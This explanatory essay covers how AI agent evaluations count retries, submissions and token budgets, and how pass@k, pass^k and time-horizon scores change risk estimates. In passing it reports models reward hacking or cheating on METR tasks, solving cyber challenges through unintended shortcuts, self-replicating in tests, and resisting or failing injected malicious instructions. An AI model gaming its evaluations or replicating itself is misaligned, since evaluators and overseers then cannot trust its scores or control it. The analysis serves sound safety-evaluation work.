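People now do more of their work after the runs, when their judgment can affect the score but can't help the agent finish. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in an older set, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Experts read the records of those two and concluded that the model could probably have solved them as intended, so both stayed in the total.

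The assessments have also become broader. The blogger Zvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's 2026 safety report on that model includes a new overall assessment of loss-of-control risk. He warns that running many tests and then forming a judgment works only if the company keeps to the spirit of its own rules.

Agents now self-replicate often enough in tests, such as Palisade's, that evaluators can count successes and have less need to estimate tiny probabilities. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also tracks models' performance on simplified self-replication tasks.

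Rare successes are still difficult to rule out in the hardest tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 newer cyber challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish. Even 75 failures in a row would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of almost 4% per run. Testing the stages of an attack separately could narrow the range of possible success rates, but only for agents that have to follow the stages the evaluators chose.

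## How evaluations count retries and computing budgets

Two evaluators can test the same agent on the same tasks and publish very different scores without either making a mistake. One may allow more attempts or a larger token budget, or count an answer that the other ignores. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) therefore treats a score as a measurement of a whole configuration, including the agent's software, the information it receives, its budget and the rules for using that budget.

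### The choices behind a score

Evaluators first choose how many times to run each task. An agent that solves a task half the time has about a 19% chance of succeeding at most once in five runs, so a few runs are weak evidence about any single task. METR noted in 2024 that results can vary a lot even when the agent and the prompt are identical and the model's randomness setting is zero. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes two comparisons of agent software that made different choices. Fan and colleagues ran each setting once per task, while HarnessTax averaged three attempts.

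Evaluators also decide how often an agent may submit within a run and what feedback it gets each time. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, resubmitting added 5 to 25 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the feedback.

Token budgets are hard to compare because papers weight tokens differently. An agent sends its history back to the model at every step, and this repeated (cached) text takes much less computation to process than new text. Sonthalia and colleagues count a cached token as a tenth of a new input token, and an output token as two. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts them all equally. A run with 4 million cached tokens, 500,000 new input tokens and 200,000 output tokens uses 1.3 million tokens by the first method and 4.7 million by the second.

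Some agents also stop before using their full budget, so *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* reports the tokens and dollars that agents actually used alongside their scores. In *When Agents Slow Down*, if an agent ends its session before using 100 million tokens, the researchers reopen the session and let it continue. This measures what the agent can do when someone keeps it working, which may be more than it would do if it decided when to stop.

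### Estimating pass@k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the formula for pass@k given earlier, $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ for c successes in n runs, is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions of the evaluation. The more obvious method, treating the observed success rate c/n as the agent's true chance per attempt and calculating 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives too low a figure on average.

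If an agent succeeds half the time, its true pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, is 75%. An evaluator can estimate this from two runs with the unbiased formula or with the simpler 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the observed success rate. Both formulas give 0% when both runs fail and 100% when both succeed, and each of these outcomes happens a quarter of the time. In the remaining half of cases, one run succeeds, and the unbiased formula gives 100% while the simpler one gives 75%. Over all cases, the unbiased formula averages 75% and the simpler one 62.5%.

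The pass@k formula requires at least k runs per task, and preferably many more. With exactly ten runs, the pass@10 estimate for a single task can only be 0% or 100%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the runs must also be independent. It criticises evaluators who apply the formula to a single program's test cases, as if each test were a separate attempt. If a program passes eight of its ten tests, this misuse gives a pass@3 of 100%, although the program is wrong. Several submissions within one run aren't independent either, because each one depends on the one before.

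### One set of results, scored in different ways

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks ten times each. It can submit several answers per run and gets no feedback on them. For each task, the table shows how many of the ten runs had a correct first submission, a correct last submission, or at least one correct submission.

| Task | First submission right | Last submission right | Any submission right |
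|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These results support at least five different scores.

| Rule | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | First submissions, averaged over all runs (17 of 40) | 42.5% |
| Last submission | The answer the agent ends with (19 of 40) | 47.5% |
| Best submission | Any correct answer in the run (24 of 40) | 60% |
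| pass@10 | Tasks with at least one correct first submission (3 of 4) | 75% |
| pass^10 | Tasks with ten correct first submissions (1 of 4) | 25% |

An evaluator could report 100% by combining pass@10 with each run's best submission, since the agent found the right answer to every task at least once. On task C, it found the right answer in four runs but submitted it last in only one.

### Which rule fits which risk

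Pass@k is a suitable measure when an actor can recognise a success or needs only one. Someone using an agent to break into a server can see immediately whether a command runs there, and nine failed attempts matter little if nobody notices them. It also suits an agent that makes many copies of itself, because the copies that work keep running whether or not anything identifies them.

The last submission is the better measure for an agent working alone, because it is the work the agent leaves behind. A best-submission score gives the agent credit for answers it found and then discarded.

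Pass^k suits work where even one failure is a serious problem. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. Even at 98%, an agent would complete ten such tasks without a failure only 82% of the time.

Defences against attack should also be scored on whether they hold in every attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which attackers make n attempts to talk the model into harmful assistance, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. The defender's pass^n is one minus the attacker's pass@n. An average per attempt can hide large differences in this score. OpenAI also reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, the chance of resisting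 a hundred in a row would be 2% at the older rate and 81% at the newer one.

METR's 2024 protocol for assessing autonomous agents averaged success over runs, although METR acknowledged that a 10% success rate might already seem risky. Most of its tasks were routine steps that an agent would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. METR argued that an agent with a 10% chance of success at each step would almost never complete dozens of them in a row. That is true if the agent gets one try at each step. If it can check its work perfectly and repeat steps safely, a 10% chance per attempt becomes a 96% chance of success within 30 attempts. The average can therefore understate the risk from an agent that checks its own work well.

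METR also objected that a rule based on succeeding at least once is noisy. An agent with a 5% success rate will succeed at least once in 40% of ten-run evaluations, so two identical evaluations would give opposite results almost half the time. A company could also repeat the evaluation until it got the result it wanted. For tasks where a single success would be a disaster, METR suggested giving the agent perhaps ten times the usual resources and letting it decide how to divide them between attempts.

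### Retry baselines and cost

If retries raise scores, a complicated agent may score well only because it makes more attempts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested this in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They compared three published agent designs with simple methods that reran a model whenever its program failed the problem's example tests.

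The simplest method called the same model up to five times. A second, "warming", increased the model's randomness with each attempt. A third, "escalation", began with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after failures.

None of the published agent designs that Kapoor and colleagues tested was significantly more accurate than warming, which means retrying a task while gradually raising the model's temperature. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't show that planning, reflection or debugging had produced the gains, because earlier researchers hadn't compared their agents with plain retries. They recommended reporting cost and accuracy together.

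The result depends on the example tests, which determined when the program stopped. HumanEval is also easy by current standards, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that more elaborate designs might help on harder work such as SWE-bench. Still, the comparison is easy to run, and there is little reason to use a new agent design that can't beat plain retries at the same cost.

Kapoor and colleagues call retrying a scientifically meaningless way to raise accuracy. That criticism is fair when an evaluation compares agent designs. In a risk assessment, it matters less whether an attacker succeeds through a clever design or a thousand attempts. The evaluator needs to know what the attempts cost and whether the attacker could recognise the one that worked.

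### How a larger budget changed AISI's estimates

In July 2026, AISI reported that its estimates of agents' cyber abilities depend on the token budget. It measured these abilities by the 80% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

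The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year. AISI had earlier estimated with the smaller budget that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every three months.

A fixed budget lowers the estimate because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a task takes a skilled person, from thousands for a minute of work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures are loose and rise faster than the roughly proportional relationship AISI fitted to its data, but both show that longer tasks need more tokens. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

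The gap between 2 and 14 hours may be somewhat overstated. AISI estimated the smaller-budget horizon by counting successes that came within the first 2.5 million tokens of a run, and an agent that knew it had only that many tokens might have worked faster. Agents in the cyber runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed also learned whether they had succeeded. This probably made little difference on the short tasks, where an agent has to find a hidden piece of text and can usually tell when it has found it.

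AISI treats it as an open question which tasks reliably benefit from larger budgets, beyond those where agents can check their own results, such as coding, cyber tasks and mathematics.

### Why a 25% gain fits with a gain of about one point

AISI also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. But in a paper on the same experiments, McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond typical budgets added only 1.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro.

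Most of the difference comes from the token budget at which each measurement starts. Published evaluations of Terminal-Bench use the equivalent of roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, and those of SWE-Bench Pro use 0.5 to 16 million. McFadyen and colleagues measured the extra gain starting from the top of each range. AISI started from 1 million, near the bottom, so its figure also includes all the improvement between 1 million and the top of the range.

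The 25% also appears to be a relative increase. AISI reports a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, but the paper's gains there were only about 12 percentage points, so the 22% can't be in points. If AISI calculated both figures the same way, a 25% gain on software tasks would be a rise from, for example, 52% to 65%.

On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at the limit. The gain was small, but the budget grew by only 37%, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points. On SWE-Bench Pro, the curve was nearly flat. The budget almost doubled for a gain of 0.3 points, or about one point per tenfold increase.

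### METR's budgets and scoring rules

METR's 2024 protocol gave an agent a budget of at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost. METR thought larger budgets were not worth the money because agents at the time generally made little use of them.

Agents now make good use of far more tokens, but METR's rule has held up better than a fixed cap because it sets larger budgets for longer tasks. The gotree rebuild cost $251, and Epoch AI estimated that it would have taken an engineer at least two weeks. At $100 an hour, METR's rule would have allowed at least $16,000 for it.

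The protocol sorted tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level before. It added up the average success rates for each level to get a total, L, and converted this to a horizon of 4^L/60 hours. An agent with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and none beyond, had an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.

Evaluators following METR's accompanying guidelines could also fix the problem and repeat a run that failed for a trivial reason, such as a crash or a refusal, or count that run as a success. METR wanted to measure what an agent could do after a little improvement. But an evaluator who repeats only the failures gives the agent extra attempts, so a reader needs to know which runs the evaluator repeated and why.

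METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its current method, which uses six independent runs per task, each with a token and time limit. METR then checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it reward hacked, fits a curve to the success rates, and reads off the 50% and 80% horizons. This measures single-attempt success, so an agent gets no extra credit for succeeding once in six runs.

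In one of METR's examples, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Over those runs, its success rate would be about two thirds if one successful attempt were enough, and about one third if every attempt had to succeed. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

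Scoring rules can matter more than the number of runs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It also has few tasks long enough to measure horizons at this level, since only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the analysis had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

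METR's July 2026 review of capability metrics starts with an agent's score as a function of what it spends, and treats familiar measures as ways of summarising that curve. An evaluator can fix the spending and compare scores, or fix a target score and compare how much each agent spends to reach it.

The choice of budget can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent scores 50% with a budget of $1 and 55% with $100, while another scores 30% with $1 and 75% with $100. The first agent ranks higher at $1, but the second ranks higher at $100 and is the only one that can reach 60% within that budget.

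The review also describes an "expenditure horizon", the highest spending at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. This measure suits tasks where agents do better at first but people gain more from additional time. It has no finite value if the agent does better at every level of spending.

### What AI companies disclose

McFadyen and colleagues looked at how 61 sources described their tests. The sources included company announcements, benchmark papers, leaderboards and system cards (also called model cards), in which companies describe a new model and its test results. Of these sources, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit, 56% did not state the number of runs per task, and 46% did not state the number of submissions per run.

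The table shows what they recorded for some releases by the three largest developers between late 2025 and spring 2026.

| Release | Benchmark | Runs per task | Submissions per run | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 announcement | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 1 | Benchmark's time limits |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 announcement | SWE-Bench Pro | Not given | Not given | Not given |
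| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 announcement | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 announcement | FrontierMath | 1 | 1 | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro model card | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro model card | SWE-Bench Pro | 1 | 1 | Not given |

Anthropic disclosed the most about its Terminal-Bench runs, but nothing about its SWE-Bench Pro runs in the same announcement. This difference may be due more to the benchmark than to the company's general policy. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard requires five runs with one submission each and doesn't let entrants change the time limits, so its rules settle these choices for any company that follows them.

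According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 averages coding scores over five trials at the highest effort setting unless it notes otherwise, but takes competitors' scores from their own cards. Adjacent scores in its comparison table may therefore come from different numbers of runs and different computing budgets.

OpenAI published both single-attempt and repeated-attempt results for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have brought it to about 96%, so most of its failures were probably on tasks it rarely or never solves. First-attempt scores alone would not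 show that retries resolved most of Astra's failures but less than a third of Sol's.

Google DeepMind summarises its safety evaluations in model cards and publishes the full results in separate reports. In the cyber tests described earlier, the company counted a challenge as solved if Gemini 3 Pro succeeded once in up to 200 attempts, according to the model's report. Its SWE-Bench Pro score comes from a single run. The two scores should be interpreted differently because allowing more attempts makes the cyber tests a more thorough search for dangerous abilities.

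Companies also correct what they report after publication. Anthropic (2026) had described a change in how it graded the BenchCAD benchmark, but hadn't yet applied it to the published runs. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results because a setting was wrong. Outsiders can find such mistakes more easily if companies publish the settings and the records of individual runs.

### Full curves and their cost

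McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets to show what both well-funded actors and those with little money could achieve. Running each task several times also shows whether a newer model solves new tasks or solves the same ones more often. In their data, both kinds of progress were more consistent than reductions in token use.

Evaluating agents with large token budgets is expensive. *When Agents Slow Down* measured performance curves up to 100 million tokens for four agents, with five sessions per task. Its compute budget allowed only 14 problems, which still comes to 28 billion tokens. With the same money, an evaluator could test many more tasks at a lower token cap. That would be the better choice for a benchmark such as HealthBench, where scores barely rose beyond 16,000 tokens.

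Token caps also keep old tasks useful for ranking models. METR's review quotes AISI as saying that without its 2.5-million-token cap, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons. But a ranking under a cap is a poor basis for concluding that a model can't do something dangerous.

Evaluators can plot score against budget from a single set of long runs. McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each long run first reached its best score, which gave them the score at every smaller budget too. The drawback is that a curve built from best submissions can never fall. If an agent finds the right answer after 2 million tokens and abandons it after 3 million, the curve still shows a success at 10 million. For an agent working alone, evaluators should also plot the score of its current answer, which can get worse as the agent continues.

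AISI is trying to reduce the cost by forecasting high-budget results from cheaper runs and by finding the smallest budget beyond which agents stop solving new tasks. Until such methods work, evaluators can at least report the slope at the end of the tested range. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it as

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where y(B) is the score, in percent, at the full budget B. An agent that scores 57% at 5 million tokens and 60% at 10 million is gaining about ten points per tenfold increase, so 60% is clearly not its limit. Evaluators who have saved their runs can calculate this without spending another token. It matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a company may cite a low score as a reason to release a model with fewer safeguards.
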